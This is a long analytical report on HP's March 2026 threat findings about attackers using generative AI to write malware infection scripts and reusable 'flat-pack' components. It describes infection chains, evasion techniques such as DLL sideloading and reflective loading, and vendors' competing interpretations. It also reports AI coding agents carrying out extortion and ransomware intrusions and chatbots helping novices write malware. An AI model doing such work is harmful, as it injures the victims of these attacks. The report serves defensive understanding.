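# HP's March 2026 report on "vibe-hacking": attackers' use of generative AI to write malware scripts

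## What HP reported and how to read a threat report

HP, the American maker of PCs and printers, publishes a Threat Insights Report every quarter. In it, the company's security researchers describe malware (software that steals from, spies on or otherwise harms a computer's owner) found on customers' machines. The edition published on 3 March 2026 covers October to December 2025. Its data come from consenting customers of HP Wolf Security, the company's range of PC security products.

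HP led with three findings. First, attackers were using generative AI to write the short scripts that bring malware onto a PC, a practice HP called "vibe-hacking". Second, attackers with no apparent connection to one another were building campaigns from the same inexpensive ready-made parts. HP called this "flat-pack" malware, like furniture the buyer assembles at home. Third, these low-effort attacks were getting past company defences.

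The campaigns HP described favoured speed and low cost over sophistication and often used basic techniques, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HP warns of AI-fuelled 'flat-pack' cyberattacks surge* (2026). Alex Holland, a principal threat researcher at HP, is quoted in ITPro's *DIY hackers are turning to 'flat-pack' malware components to speed up attacks* as saying that attackers "are not using AI to raise the bar", only to move faster with less effort. He was bothered that such campaigns still work.

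### How malware reaches an office PC

Attacks like these happen in several small steps, which security researchers call an infection chain. The first step is the lure, which is an email, document or website that persuades someone to click a link or open a file. Fake invoices are common lures. Email carried 58% of the threats HP counted in late 2025 and browser downloads carried 23%, according to *HP Wolf Security Report Finds Attackers More Industrious Than Ever* (Reutsky, 2026), an industry analyst's account of the full report.

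Opening the file starts an infection script, a short program that fetches and starts the next stage. Attackers tend to write it in a language that Windows can already run, such as JavaScript or PowerShell (Microsoft's language for administering computers), so the victim doesn't need to install anything extra. They often also obfuscate the script, rewriting its code to make it hard for people and scanners to read. HP saw signs of AI at this step.

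The script then brings in a loader, a program that installs or starts other malware. One loader can deliver many kinds of malware, so a criminal can sell the same loader to many others. In some campaigns HP described, the loader arrived inside an image file and ran only in the PC's memory, which hid it from tools that scan files on the disk.

The payload is the last stage of an attack and the part that does the harm. Most of the campaigns HP described delivered either infostealers, which copy passwords, browser cookies and similar data, or remote access trojans, which let an attacker control the PC remotely.

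Both of HP's new labels concern the middle of this chain. According to ITPro, HP's researchers noted that attackers typically change the lures and payloads from one campaign to the next but reuse the scripts and installers in between. "Flat-pack" refers to these reused parts, and "vibe-hacking" refers to attackers using AI to write scripts, which HP thinks is now happening.

### Where the defences sit

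The first defence against a malicious email is the email gateway scanner, which checks messages before they reach the user's inbox and can block attachments or links it identifies as dangerous. It does not stop files that the user downloads from websites, so many companies rely on web filters that block sites with a bad reputation. Attackers get round these filters by storing their files on reputable sites.

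Antivirus software on a PC has traditionally relied on signature detection, which compares each file with a store of known malicious files and code patterns. This works well on malware that someone has already catalogued but badly on anything new. The security vendor WatchGuard (2026) reported that 23% of the malware its products detected had evaded signature-based detection.

Behavioural detection identifies malware by what it does when it runs rather than by what it looks like. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) summarises an intrusion of 3 June 2026 that the security company Huntress investigated. The intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran what Huntress judged to be an AI-written script, which listed the users, computers and groups in the company's network directory and saved them to spreadsheets. The script was a one-off, so no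 signature existed for it. But most programs on an office PC never copy the whole company directory, so a behavioural tool can raise an alarm when one does, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

HP's two labels have opposite implications for signature detection. Once someone has catalogued a loader that many unrelated attackers share, signature detection has plenty to match, but it has very little to match in a script that an AI model writes anew for each campaign.

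Isolation software opens risky files and links inside a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one, so that malware which runs there cannot reach the PC. This works even when the software does not recognise the malware. HP sells an isolation product, Sure Click, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that other defences fail. The report's figures also come from Sure Click.

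### What HP's figures count

Sure Click lets malware run inside its virtual machine, so HP can record the whole infection chain, whereas a gateway would have captured only an attachment. HP describes its sample as threats that had evaded detection tools and reached the PC. The report is therefore a good source on what gets through but a poor one on how much malicious activity there is, since anything an outer filter stops never enters the sample. For scale, Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first three months of 2026.

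The figure that HP's coverage repeated most was that at least 14% of the email threats Sure Click caught had bypassed one or more gateway scanners, up three points on the previous quarter. This is a share of the threats that HP found on PCs, so it does not mean that gateways miss about one malicious email in seven. If a gateway blocks 999 malicious messages and lets one through, only that one can enter HP's count. The figure also covers every email threat in the sample, whether or not AI was involved. In the next edition, HP Wolf Security (2026) put the share at 11%, the same as before the rise.

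Scripts and executables (ordinary program files) together made up 38% of threats in the quarter, eight percentage points more than in the previous one. This increase also doesn't show an effect of AI-written scripts, because the category combines both file types. Reutsky reports that malicious executables were the leading file type that Sure Click stopped, and that most of them came from web downloads. One of the campaigns behind those downloads used a fake Microsoft Teams website and a tampered installer, with no suggestion that AI was involved.

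Reutsky's account gives no percentage for the AI finding itself. It names one campaign and describes what the campaign's scripts looked like. This is normal for threat reports, which mix counts from telemetry (the records that security software sends back to its maker) with case studies that researchers choose because they are new or instructive. A case study can show that something happens, but not how often.

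### From "vibe coding" to "vibe-hacking"

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. He meant a way of programming in which the programmer tells an AI model what they want, accepts the code with little or no review, and pastes error messages back in until the program mostly works.

People were already using "vibe hacking" loosely by that June. LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025) took the term from an article by Matthew Gault in Wired and applied it to AI-assisted attacks in general, from malware to phishing kits, by both novices and experts. An executive at a security-testing firm, who spoke to LeadDev for the same piece, instead took it to mean manipulating a team's culture and trust, for instance with AI-generated messages.

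Two months later, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave the term a more specific and more alarming meaning. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) credits the term to security researchers and uses it for criminals "using coding agents to actively execute operations on victim networks". A coding agent is an AI model that can run commands, so it can carry out a task as well as write code for it. In the case the report describes, one criminal used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, in an extortion operation against what may have been 17 or more organisations.

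The same report also has case studies of people with few technical skills who used Claude to develop malware. Anthropic filed those cases under "no-code malware" rather than vibe hacking, and HP's use of "vibe-hacking" in March 2026 is much closer to that category than to the extortion case. In HP's sense, an attacker asks an AI model for an infection script and uses the result in a campaign, so the AI's part is over before the victim opens the email. In ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*, Robert McArdle of the security company Trend Micro similarly described existing malware that looked as if someone had "vibe coded" it, and "vibe coding" is arguably the better term for what HP found.

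Early news coverage conflated different meanings of "vibe hacking". The Star's *'Vibe hacking' puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals* (2025) opened with beginners who trick chatbots into helping them write malicious programs, then quoted Anthropic on "a concerning evolution in AI-assisted cybercrime". Anthropic was describing an operation in which the AI was an active operator as well as an adviser. Even that operation was less automatic than some of the coverage implied. OODA Loop repeated a statement by Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end", but that November Anthropic described humans as "very much still in the loop" and directing the work.

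HP's report then went through the same process. The Guardian Nigeria's headline, *Cybercriminals deploy AI-built malware in new attack wave*, extends a finding about scripts to malware as a whole, although the article correctly says that attackers used AI to generate infection scripts. The payloads in that campaign were Formbook and XWorm, and at least XWorm was not new, since HP had written about it more than a year earlier. ITPro placed the use of AI at a different step, reporting that attackers had used it to create the fake invoice.

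These slips matter because each version of the story would call for a different response. HP did not report AI agents breaking into office PCs or a new generation of password stealers that no security product has encountered. Readers will conclude the first if they apply Anthropic's sense of "vibe-hacking" to HP's report, and will worry about the second if they take "AI-built malware" literally.

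The evidence also differs, because Anthropic runs Claude and could link the extortion to particular accounts, which it then banned. HP had only the scripts, and inferred AI's involvement from their clean structure and many comments. Reutsky's account of one campaign allows for another explanation, that the attackers bought the script with operating instructions already written into it.

### The report in HP's own series

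HP had been reporting scripts of this sort for well over a year before it called them vibe-hacking. In September 2024, HP (2024) described a campaign that targeted French speakers with scripts its researchers believed were written with the help of generative AI. HP noted that evidence of attackers using AI to write code had been limited, and its researcher Patrick Schläpfer called the finding significant for that reason.

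HP's next edition, *Hiding in Plain Site* (January 2025), covers "malware-by-numbers" kits and a malicious web page that showed similar signs of AI authorship and delivered XWorm. The attackers in the kit campaigns hid the same code in images on file-hosting sites such as archive.org, and used the same loader to install different payloads. HP's March 2026 account of flat-pack malware is very similar, including the images on archive.org. The March 2026 labels were new, but HP had already described attackers using AI and ready-made parts, so the report is better evidence that these practices continued than that they had just begun.

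AI has not been the main theme of every report in the series. The first key finding in the December edition was a campaign in which attackers impersonated the Colombian Public Prosecutor's Office (HP Wolf Security, 2025). The June 2026 edition put the abuse of legitimate remote-support tools first (HP Wolf Security, 2026). Further down its list were fake tools for recovering lost cryptocurrency wallets, whose emoji-filled scripts HP judged "likely vibe-coded". The scripts themselves stole credentials and wallet data, so in this case the code that HP attributed to AI was the payload.

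## The three campaigns, step by step

HP's March 2026 findings are based mainly on three campaigns. One began with a fake invoice, another used a kit of shared parts, and the third offered a fake Microsoft Teams installer. All three needed the victim to click, open or install something, so the attackers put much of their effort into making that step look normal.

### The fake invoice and the detour to Booking.com

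The victim receives a PDF that looks like an invoice and has a link leading to the malware. The malware isn't in the PDF itself, so a scanner that examines the file finds only a link, which many real invoices also contain.

The link leads to a legitimate website that attackers have compromised. Web filters tend to let it through because the site still has a good reputation. HP Wolf Security also saw that attackers using PDF lures in early 2026 often relied on compromised sites or trusted online services rather than their own servers.

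When the victim clicks on an invoice, the compromised site starts a download and immediately redirects the browser to the real Booking.com. The redirect is meant to convince the victim that the file came from the trusted travel site. HP's researchers called this a "simple but effective technique", according to MSSP Alert's *Attackers Relying More on AI, Inexpensive Components in Campaigns, HP Says*.

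The victim probably had to open the downloaded file to start the infection, although Reutsky writes that this "drive-thru" visit to the malicious site was enough. Browsers save a downloaded script file but do not normally run it. According to HP's caption to its picture of the redirect, the redirect was meant to reinforce trust in the downloaded file, which matters only if the victim still has to open it.

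HP had earlier found attackers exploiting the same brand in a way that took more work. Pipeline, a technology magazine, describes fake travel sites that copied Booking.com's branding and showed blurred content behind a cookie banner. Clicking "Accept" downloaded a malicious JavaScript file, and opening it installed XWorm, one of the two payloads in the invoice campaign. Those attackers had to build lookalike sites and keep them online, and defenders could block each site they found. The invoice campaign needed no lookalike site because the victim ended up on the real Booking.com, which few companies would block.

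The downloaded JavaScript file only fetches the next stage, a PowerShell script. Unusually, this script is full of comments, which are explanatory notes that the computer ignores, and the attackers had not obfuscated it at all. By contrast, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined campaigns that spread a password stealer called DarkCloud and found that "almost every stage is obfuscated or protected".

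A readable script is easier for a scanner or an analyst to understand, but also easier for the attacker to adapt. Reutsky describes the code as template-style, so that an operator can quickly fill in new details for the next campaign. HP counts this layout and the comments among its signs of AI.

The script leads to two payloads, the infostealer Formbook and the remote access trojan XWorm. According to Reutsky, both can steal browser cookies, which keep people logged in to websites. An attacker with the right cookie can often get into an account without the password.

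### One kit behind several campaigns

Victims of the attacks HP labelled "flat-pack" saw quite different things. Some received an email attachment that appeared to be a Word document. Others, at organisations in Latin America, opened an image file and saw what looked like a web page from Bancolombia, a leading Colombian bank.

The false Word documents used a double file extension. Windows uses a file's extension, the letters after the last dot in its name, to determine how to open it. Reutsky gives the example of "filename.docx.exe", which Windows treats as a program. Windows hides familiar extensions by default, so many users would see only "filename.docx". In its June 2026 edition, HP Wolf Security describes a version of this trick in which the attacker also gave the file a document's icon.

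The Bancolombia lure used SVG, an image format made up of text instructions for drawing a picture. An SVG file can also contain links and scripts, and it opens in a web browser. Attackers can therefore use one to show a convincing bank page without setting up a fake bank website, so a web filter has no suspicious address to check.

The bank page persuaded victims to unpack a password-protected archive (a compressed file, such as a ZIP) and run what was inside. A password can stop a security scanner from inspecting an archive while still allowing the victim to open it. HP Wolf Security says that in a similar campaign in early 2026, where the PDF lure supplied the password, the protection would have made the archive harder for some gateway scanners to inspect. A password also suits the story, since people expect a bank to protect its documents.

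Attackers often use archives to carry malware. Archives accounted for 36% of the threats HP caught in the last quarter of 2025, according to Reutsky, and 45% in the previous quarter, according to SecurityBrief UK.

Once the victim had run the file, the campaigns followed the same path. A script downloaded an image from the Internet Archive (archive.org), a digital library open to public uploads. The attackers had hidden a loader inside the image, built with .NET, Microsoft's platform for writing and running programs. A PowerShell script then extracted the loader and started it.

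Viewing such an image does not infect a PC, because another program must extract and run the hidden code. That separation helps the attackers because, as HP explained in January 2025, an image from a well-known website looks harmless to a web filter. A company could block all of archive.org to stop a few bad files, but its staff would lose access to a large library.

The PowerShell script started the loader through reflective loading, which places code directly in the PC's memory without saving it as a program file. Security software may still detect the attack, because disk scanners can examine the script and the image, and some products also inspect memory or monitor what PowerShell does.

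At the end of the chain, the campaigns diverged again. The campaign with the Bancolombia lure delivered AsyncRAT, a remote access trojan. Another delivered DarkCloud, which communicates with its operators through the messaging service Telegram, so they don't have to run a control server. In its June 2026 edition, HP Wolf Security noted the same advantage in the fake wallet-recovery tool, which sent stolen files to a channel on the chat service Discord.

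Neither payload was unusual. AsyncRAT is open source, so attackers can get it for free. HP estimated that infostealers made up 57% of the most prevalent malware families in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cybercrime, found that "malware-as-a-service", in which developers supply malware to other criminals for a fee, dominated the infostealer business that year.

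HP bases its case for a shared kit on what its researchers called "identical intermediate stages". Most of the components came from hacking forums, according to MSSP Alert, and needed only small changes, such as a new address for downloading the payload.

Matching code alone does not prove that the attackers were unrelated. One group could have run both campaigns with its own tools, stealing passwords in one and taking control of PCs in the other. A criminal delivery service could also have installed malware for several customers. ITPro repeats HP's description of the groups as unrelated but does not explain how HP ruled out these alternatives.

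The forum sales make HP's reading plausible, because someone who sells a component to one criminal can easily sell it to another. The similar kits HP reported in January 2025 don't independently confirm it, though, since HP inferred those from matching parts too.

Unit 42's work gives some outside support for the idea that criminals can swap these parts. In the DarkCloud campaigns it studied, phishing emails carried archives containing a script that fetched the next stage from an open file server. HP found DarkCloud at the end of a chain that went through an image on archive.org. The infostealer therefore reached victims by at least two routes, and HP's shared route led to at least two payloads.

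### The fake Microsoft Teams installer

The Teams campaign reached victims when they searched the web for Microsoft Teams, so the attackers did not need to send an email. They got their own site to appear through search engine poisoning, which means manipulating search rankings to push a malicious page towards the top, and malvertising, which means using online adverts to spread malware.

A victim who went looking for the program has less reason to be wary than someone who receives an unexpected invoice.

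The fake site imitated Microsoft's and offered an installer that installed the real Teams along with the attackers' files. This is probably the campaign's most effective deception, because the victim got the working copy of Teams they wanted. A failed installation might have led them to call the IT department.

The hidden part of the installation used three files. The first was a genuine program from the video editor CapCut, with a valid digital signature, which lets Windows check who published the program and whether anyone has altered it since. The second was a tampered library, a file of code that other programs load when they run. The third was a malware container with a PDF's name.

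When the CapCut program started, it loaded the tampered library. The library then opened the false PDF, unpacked the malware and ran it. Security researchers call the first step DLL sideloading, after the Windows name for such libraries (dynamic-link libraries). It works because many Windows programs look for a library in their own folder first and will load a false one if it has the right name.

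Dividing the work this way makes each file look less suspicious. The installer starts an authentic program, whose signature remains valid because nobody has changed it. The library does the unpacking but does not contain the final malware, and the container cannot run by itself. A security tool that checks only the program's signature will find nothing wrong.

The malicious library is the easiest part of the attack to detect. In an early 2026 campaign that used a signed copy of the programming language Python in the same way, HP Wolf Security found that the library had no signature and was slightly larger than the real one. Attackers keep using the technique anyway. A campaign in HP Wolf Security's December 2025 edition used sideloading with a signed Microsoft program to deliver an infostealer called Phantom Stealer.

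The Teams chain ended by installing OysterLoader, a backdoor (a program that gives attackers continuing access to a PC). *Malicious Teams Installers Drop Oyster Malware*, by Blackpoint Cyber, a security company that investigated similar attacks, says that Oyster can profile the infected system and install more malware. Reutsky notes that it often appears before ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. An infection that begins when one employee installs Teams can therefore affect the whole company.

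Oyster was well established when HP wrote about it. *Hackers Spread Oyster Malware Through Fake Microsoft Teams Installer*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), says it first appeared in mid-2023 and links it to Rhysida ransomware operations. Attackers had often spread it through fake adverts for PuTTY and WinSCP, two programs for working with remote computers. IT staff are among the main users of such programs, and their accounts tend to have unusually wide access.

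The fake Teams site was an old lure too. The security company Rapid7 (2024) investigated three incidents in which people looking for Teams on search engines such as Google and Bing reached lookalike sites, one of which misspelt "Microsoft" in its address. ThaiCERT's *Fake Microsoft Teams and Google Meet Download Pages Distribute Oyster Backdoor Malware* shows attackers also faking download pages for Google's video-call service.

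The lure and the backdoor stayed much the same, but the steps between them changed. Hackread's *Fake Teams Installers Dropping Oyster Backdoor (aka Broomstick)* reports that in the attacks Blackpoint Cyber investigated, the criminals signed the fake installers with certificates in other companies' names. Those installers added a malicious library and a scheduled task that ran every 11 minutes. The attack in HP's report used the CapCut program and the false PDF instead. Borrowing a program helps the attackers because a certificate authority can revoke a certificate that criminals misuse, but has little reason to revoke CapCut's.

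The Teams campaign shows the reverse of HP's flat-pack pattern. Its operators seem to have found a reliable lure and to keep revising what follows it. The campaign still supports HP's broader point that attackers save effort by reusing what works, but it is weak evidence that unrelated groups buy a common kit.

### Where the signs of AI appear

Reutsky and MSSP Alert both connect signs of AI only to the fake invoice campaign. MSSP Alert also quotes the researchers' more general remark that they were "seeing more activity that exhibits 'vibe coding' traits", but does not link it to the archive.org kit or the Teams installer.

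The two accounts differ slightly on which part of the invoice campaign AI may have produced. Reutsky points to the commented PowerShell script, while MSSP Alert refers to "the loader used in the attacks". They may mean the same thing, since a script that fetches and starts malware functions as a loader.

Reutsky says several campaigns shared a .NET loader and a dropper (a program that carries and installs other malware), and takes this as a sign of a commercial toolkit. If MSSP Alert means the .NET loader that came later in the chain, the person who used AI might have been the toolkit's seller, and the attacker who sent the invoices might only have bought the result.

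Neither account reports any sign of AI in the other campaigns' lures, the Bancolombia page and the false Teams site, though attackers could have used it to make them. Holland told MSSP Alert that criminals had previously used AI mostly for simple tasks such as writing phishing emails and generating fake websites, but criminals also made such lures for years without it.

Reuse is easier to document in these campaigns than either purchases or AI:

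| Campaign | What the attackers bought | What they reused | HP's signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice and Booking.com redirect | Uncertain. The PowerShell script may have come from a seller, and the shared .NET parts suggest a commercial toolkit | Existing malware (Formbook and XWorm) and, apparently, the shared .NET loader and dropper | Many comments, clean structure and template-like code |
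| Archive.org kit | Most components, from hacking forums | The same middle stages, with code hidden in images, under different lures and payloads | None reported |
| Fake Teams installer | Probably advertising space; no reported purchase of malware | A familiar lure, the real Teams, a signed CapCut program and a backdoor dating from 2023 | None reported |

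## Three readings of the findings

Security companies agree that attackers use AI to write code, but they disagree about how much difference it makes. HP sees cheap attacks that detection cannot keep up with. Unit 42 sees much the same malware as before, written in a new way. Check Point, Google's threat intelligence group and Cisco's research team, Talos, point to more serious uses of AI by capable attackers. All but HP were writing about AI-assisted attacks in general, so the dispute is less about HP's three campaigns than about the significance of scripts like the one behind the fake invoice.

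### HP: contain what detection will miss

Alex Holland and Ian Pratt, HP's global head of security for personal systems, have made the company's case in public. It runs like this:

1. Attackers use AI and ready-made parts to work faster and more cheaply, not to make better malware.
2. Basic campaigns still get past company defences, so attackers have little reason to improve them.
3. Attackers can now make a new variant in minutes, so a defence that has to recognise each one falls behind.
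4. Companies should therefore open risky files and links in isolation instead of relying on software to judge which are safe.

Holland told MSSP Alert that when simple tactics are good enough, "attackers don't have much incentive to improve the quality of their malware". If he is right, crude code is a sign of weak defences rather than a lack of skill, and better defences might push attackers to write better code. He expects attackers to rely on AI more heavily at every stage as the tools improve, and to put more work into lures tailored to particular victims.

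HP's 2024 and 2026 statements about AI can seem contradictory because they use "the bar" in two senses. In September 2024, HP said that AI was "lowering the bar" for criminals, meaning the skill they need to get started. In 2026, Holland said that attackers were not using AI to raise the bar, meaning the quality of their attacks. Both statements can be true if AI lets more people produce the same mediocre malware.

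Attackers can also use the time they save on code to work on other parts of an attack. HP argued in January 2025 that kits and AI free attackers to experiment with ways of avoiding detection and tricking victims. The invoice campaign fits that description, since it combined a plain PowerShell script with a clever detour to Booking.com.

Pratt had recommended isolation well before the "vibe-hacking" report. In September 2025, when HP described attackers chaining tools already on victims' PCs, he called containment and isolation "essential". He recommended isolation again a few months later, this time because attackers were using animated lures and imitating trusted brands. "Even strong detection tools will miss some threats," he says in Digital IT News' *HP Wolf Security Reports Animated Lures Trick Users Into Malware Infections*.

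HP's case for isolation would therefore hold even if AI wrote none of the scripts. AI strengthens that case only through speed. If security tools catch AI-written variants as often as any others, AI adds nothing to HP's existing argument.

Holland calls detection an important part of a security strategy, and HP does not propose that companies give it up. Reutsky, who accepts most of HP's reading, advises companies to consider isolation alongside their detection tools. HP's argument is strongest when it rests only on the claim that detection will sometimes fail and that a company should have something in place for when it does.

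### Unit 42: a new way of writing the same malware

Unit 42 starts from what malware has to do. An infostealer must read the passwords saved in a browser and send them to the attacker, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. From there the argument goes:

1. AI changes how attackers write malware, but not what the malware does on a victim's PC.
2. Behavioural detection therefore works as well on AI-written malware as on any other.
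3. Most "AI malware" is research code, material for testing security products, or ordinary malware that borrows the name of a well-known AI product.
4. Existing defences are therefore sufficient, and companies do not need a new kind of detection.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a study of about 400 samples, argues that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza, the group's senior director of threat intelligence, argues that this is because the techniques for breaking into a computer depend on that computer's technology, not the attacker's. A Windows PC has the same weak points whether a person or an AI is looking for them.

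The claim about research code and branding concerns how often companies will encounter AI-written malware, while the claim about behaviour concerns whether they can detect it. Criminals could use such malware far more often without it becoming harder to detect. Piazza allows for this, saying his assessment will probably change as more attackers adopt AI.

Some of the confusion comes from branding. Unit 42 deliberately kept its collection broad, and it included cryptocurrency miners (programs that use a victim's computer to earn digital money) with "ChatGPT" in their filenames. These programs can harm whoever installs them, but they are not evidence that AI can write malware.

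Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) came to similar conclusions. It found that most AI-enabled activity added to attackers' existing methods rather than replacing them, and it called behavioural detection essential.

Unit 42's own analysts are less confident that defenders can match the speed of AI-assisted attacks. Piazza says companies that mainly detect attacks and then respond may struggle if AI makes attacks faster or larger in scale. He would put more emphasis on prevention, because security staff can't be expected to handle a flood of extra alerts. That is close to HP's view. Richard Emerson, who manages Unit 42's reactive intelligence, agrees that AI has not created fundamentally new routes of attack but is more worried about the future. He expects autonomous attacks eventually to outpace human defenders, who will then need AI of their own.

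Speed matters even when an attacker's methods are familiar. In an intrusion that Unit 42 investigated in 2026, a ransomware attacker's AI agents did in under ten hours what would normally take human teams about two weeks, according to its report *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. The attacker needed no previously unknown software flaw. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise describe AI agents that used standard tools and left recognisable traces. Both reports support the idea that AI-assisted attacks can still be recognised as attacks. But defenders have to notice the traces in time, and a study of malware files cannot show whether they will.

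### Check Point, Google and Talos: the scripts are the visible edge

A script full of helpful comments is easy to suspect of being AI-written. A polished program is not, and this difference is the basis of the case against Holland's "not raising the bar". No single company makes the whole argument, but together their positions amount to this:

1. AI's part in an attack is easiest to see in crude work and often leaves no sign in a finished tool.
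2. Capable attackers use AI to build better tools and to carry out live intrusions.
3. Researchers who judge by suspicious-looking scripts will therefore see mostly the less impressive uses of AI.
4. To say that attackers are not using AI to raise the bar understates what has changed.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) takes the strongest position. It accepts that AI previously made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible, but says that AI has now "crossed from assistant to operator", doing hands-on work inside victims' networks, and that this practice has spread from state-backed groups to ordinary criminals. The report is also the source of the claim that AI's involvement is often invisible in the finished product.

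In late 2025, Google was concerned about malware that uses AI while it runs. It described a program that, once on a victim's computer, gets commands from a language model instead of carrying them in its own code. This complicates Unit 42's argument, because AI here affects how the malware executes as well as how it was written. It doesn't defeat the argument, because the program still has to collect documents and send them out, and a behavioural tool can look for both. Google called the case only "an early indicator" of how threats were developing.

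By September 2026, Google's researchers had gone further. Woollacott (2026), in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, reports their view that every attacker probably uses AI in some capacity, along with a warning about agentic tools. If they are right, knowing that AI helped write a particular script does very little to identify the attacker.

Talos, by contrast, emphasises the attacker's own skill. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), a study of prompts that attackers had typed into AI tools, reports that beginners got limited results while advanced users built "astonishing capabilities". Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) stresses that hackers of all skill levels were using AI to develop attacks. Talos can therefore agree with HP about beginners and still think Holland's remark is wrong about experts.

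Holland could reasonably reply that he was describing the campaigns HP catches on office PCs, which may never include a state-backed group's best tools. His remark could be accurate about everyday malware but misleading about attackers as a whole.

Polished malware with no sign of AI could have been written with or without it, so the finished code is not evidence that attackers used AI without leaving traces. That claim needs other evidence, such as an attacker's prompts or the AI provider's records.

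Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), researchers at Anthropic, say in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that real attacks challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how much risk they pose. This supports the case against "not raising the bar", since an attacker may become more dangerous without becoming more sophisticated. It also fits HP's main complaint that unsophisticated attacks work.

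### What each company sells

HP's conclusion favours isolation, which HP sells. Unit 42's favours detection, which Palo Alto Networks sells, and Unit 42 credits the company's products with catching the samples in its malware study. But Palo Alto Networks also lists browser isolation among its products on Unit 42's website, and Unit 42 ends its account of the ten-hour intrusion by promoting a service against AI-driven threats, so Palo Alto Networks could make money from any of the three readings.

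The others have products to sell too. In a March 2026 bulletin, Check Point Research (2026) describes a software flaw and then names a Check Point product that protects against it. Cisco Talos (2025) says that part of its job is to build detection logic for Cisco's products. Google sells security services and AI models, and both Google and Anthropic have a reason to show that they police the misuse of their models. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence. Reutsky's employer, Keypoint Intelligence, has a looser connection, since it sells research on the print industry, in which HP is a major manufacturer.

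A company with a commercial interest in a claim has a reason to make it whether or not it is true, so the company's word is weak evidence. The claim may still be true. HP may sell isolation because its engineers concluded that detection misses too much, and Palo Alto Networks may sell behavioural detection because it works.

Ignoring companies with a commercial interest would also leave little to read, because security products collect much of the available evidence about attacks and their makers decide what to publish. These companies are more likely to select evidence that favors their products than to invent it. A company that sells isolation will naturally look for attacks that detection missed, while one that sells detection will count those it caught. Readers can check what the sample included, what the company compared it with, and whether anyone selling a different product found the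 same thing.

### Agreement on speed, and four disagreements

All three camps agree that AI speeds up the development of attacks. Holland says so directly, Unit 42 points to how quickly criminals produce new versions of malware, and Check Point treats the speedup as already familiar. The security company Sophos (2026) also found that development and testing had become much faster, though the techniques were familiar. This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement among rivals usually is, because all of these companies can cite faster attacks as a reason to buy their products.

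The three readings differ on whether researchers can tell that AI wrote a piece of code. If Check Point is right, HP's method of looking for comments and tidy structure misses the better AI-assisted malware. It may also flag code that a person wrote. The question matters least to Unit 42's argument, which works the same way whether a person or AI wrote the code.

HP and Unit 42 disagree more sharply over whether AI helps attacks get past defences. HP thinks each quickly made variant gives detection tools another chance to fail, while Unit 42 says the AI component does not evade detection at all. They are partly talking about different tools, since a variant that defeats signature detection may not defeat behavioural detection. But a behavioural tool usually has to let a program start before it can analyse it, and may misclassify the program or flag it too late. To settle this, researchers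 would need to compare how often AI-assisted and other attacks get through.

The companies also differ on how they expect AI to change the population of attackers. Reutsky, following HP, thinks that the number and variety of attacks may grow even if the average attacker becomes no more skilled. Unit 42 sees many people experimenting with AI malware but few getting it to work against a defended company. Talos expects already skilled attackers to gain the most, and Check Point sees ordinary criminals taking up methods that were once limited to states. AI could easily bring in more beginners and make experts more capable at the same time.

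The last disagreement is over what companies should do. HP would isolate risky files and links, while Unit 42 would rely on several layers of existing detection, and Piazza wants more prevention as well. Live intrusions complicate both answers. The ten-hour attack began at a public API, a connection through which programs exchange data, so opening email attachments in a virtual machine would not have kept the attacker out. After that attack, Unit 42 advised automating "containment", meaning cutting off stolen accounts and affected systems once someone has spotted an intruder. Holland also recommends containment, but he means isolating a file before anyone knows whether it is dangerous.

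## Did AI write the scripts?

AI may well have written the commented PowerShell script in the fake invoice campaign, but HP's published evidence does not prove it. People also write code with the features HP took as signs of AI, especially when they write it for others to use.

### How firmly HP made the claim

HP's public wording was firmer than its researchers' wording in the report. According to MSSP Alert, the researchers wrote that attackers "seem to be increasingly mirroring legitimate development practices", such as AI-assisted scripting. The "vibe coding" traits they listed describe the code rather than identify its author. Reutsky's summary of the report is more cautious still, allowing that the attackers may have bought the script.

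In its press release, HP dropped these reservations and said attackers were using AI to generate infection scripts. Holland was just as direct, telling MSSP Alert that attackers "have been adopting AI for more complex tasks", including scripts that download and install payloads. He may know of cases that HP has not published, but the invoice script alone is too little evidence for such a firm claim.

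HP had done much the same in September 2024. It claimed "Evidence of Attackers Using AI to Generate Malware" in the headline of its press release. Further down, HP said only that it believed AI had helped write the scripts, and it captioned a sample of the code as "likely" AI-assisted. HP also said the campaign showed that AI was accelerating attacks, but one campaign of uncertain authorship cannot show that.

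HP was more careful in June 2026, when HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2026) described the wallet stealer's code as consistent with code "produced or heavily modified through AI assistance". That wording allows for a person having written the first version, and "consistent with" means only that AI could have produced such code.

### The signs of AI and their other explanations

Four other cases are detailed enough to test the signs on. Two come from HP: the 2024 campaign that delivered AsyncRAT to French speakers, and the wallet stealer. The third comes from *PureRAT*, an analysis by the security company Symantec of fake job offers that led to a remote access trojan. The fourth is the June 2026 intrusion that Huntress investigated.

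Analysts most often cite verbose comments as evidence of AI use. In the AsyncRAT scripts, comments explained each line of code. Schläpfer argued that attackers usually obscure what their code does, so detailed comments suggest that they used an AI assistant. Symantec found a detailed comment in Vietnamese on virtually every step of one PureRAT script. It considers this rare in scripts written without AI, particularly malicious ones, which usually have few comments or none.

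This reasoning works better for attackers who write code for their own use than for people who write malware to sell, because buyers need to know which parts to change. Comments become weaker evidence of AI as the trade in ready-made parts becomes more common, so HP's flat-pack finding undermines its vibe-hacking finding.

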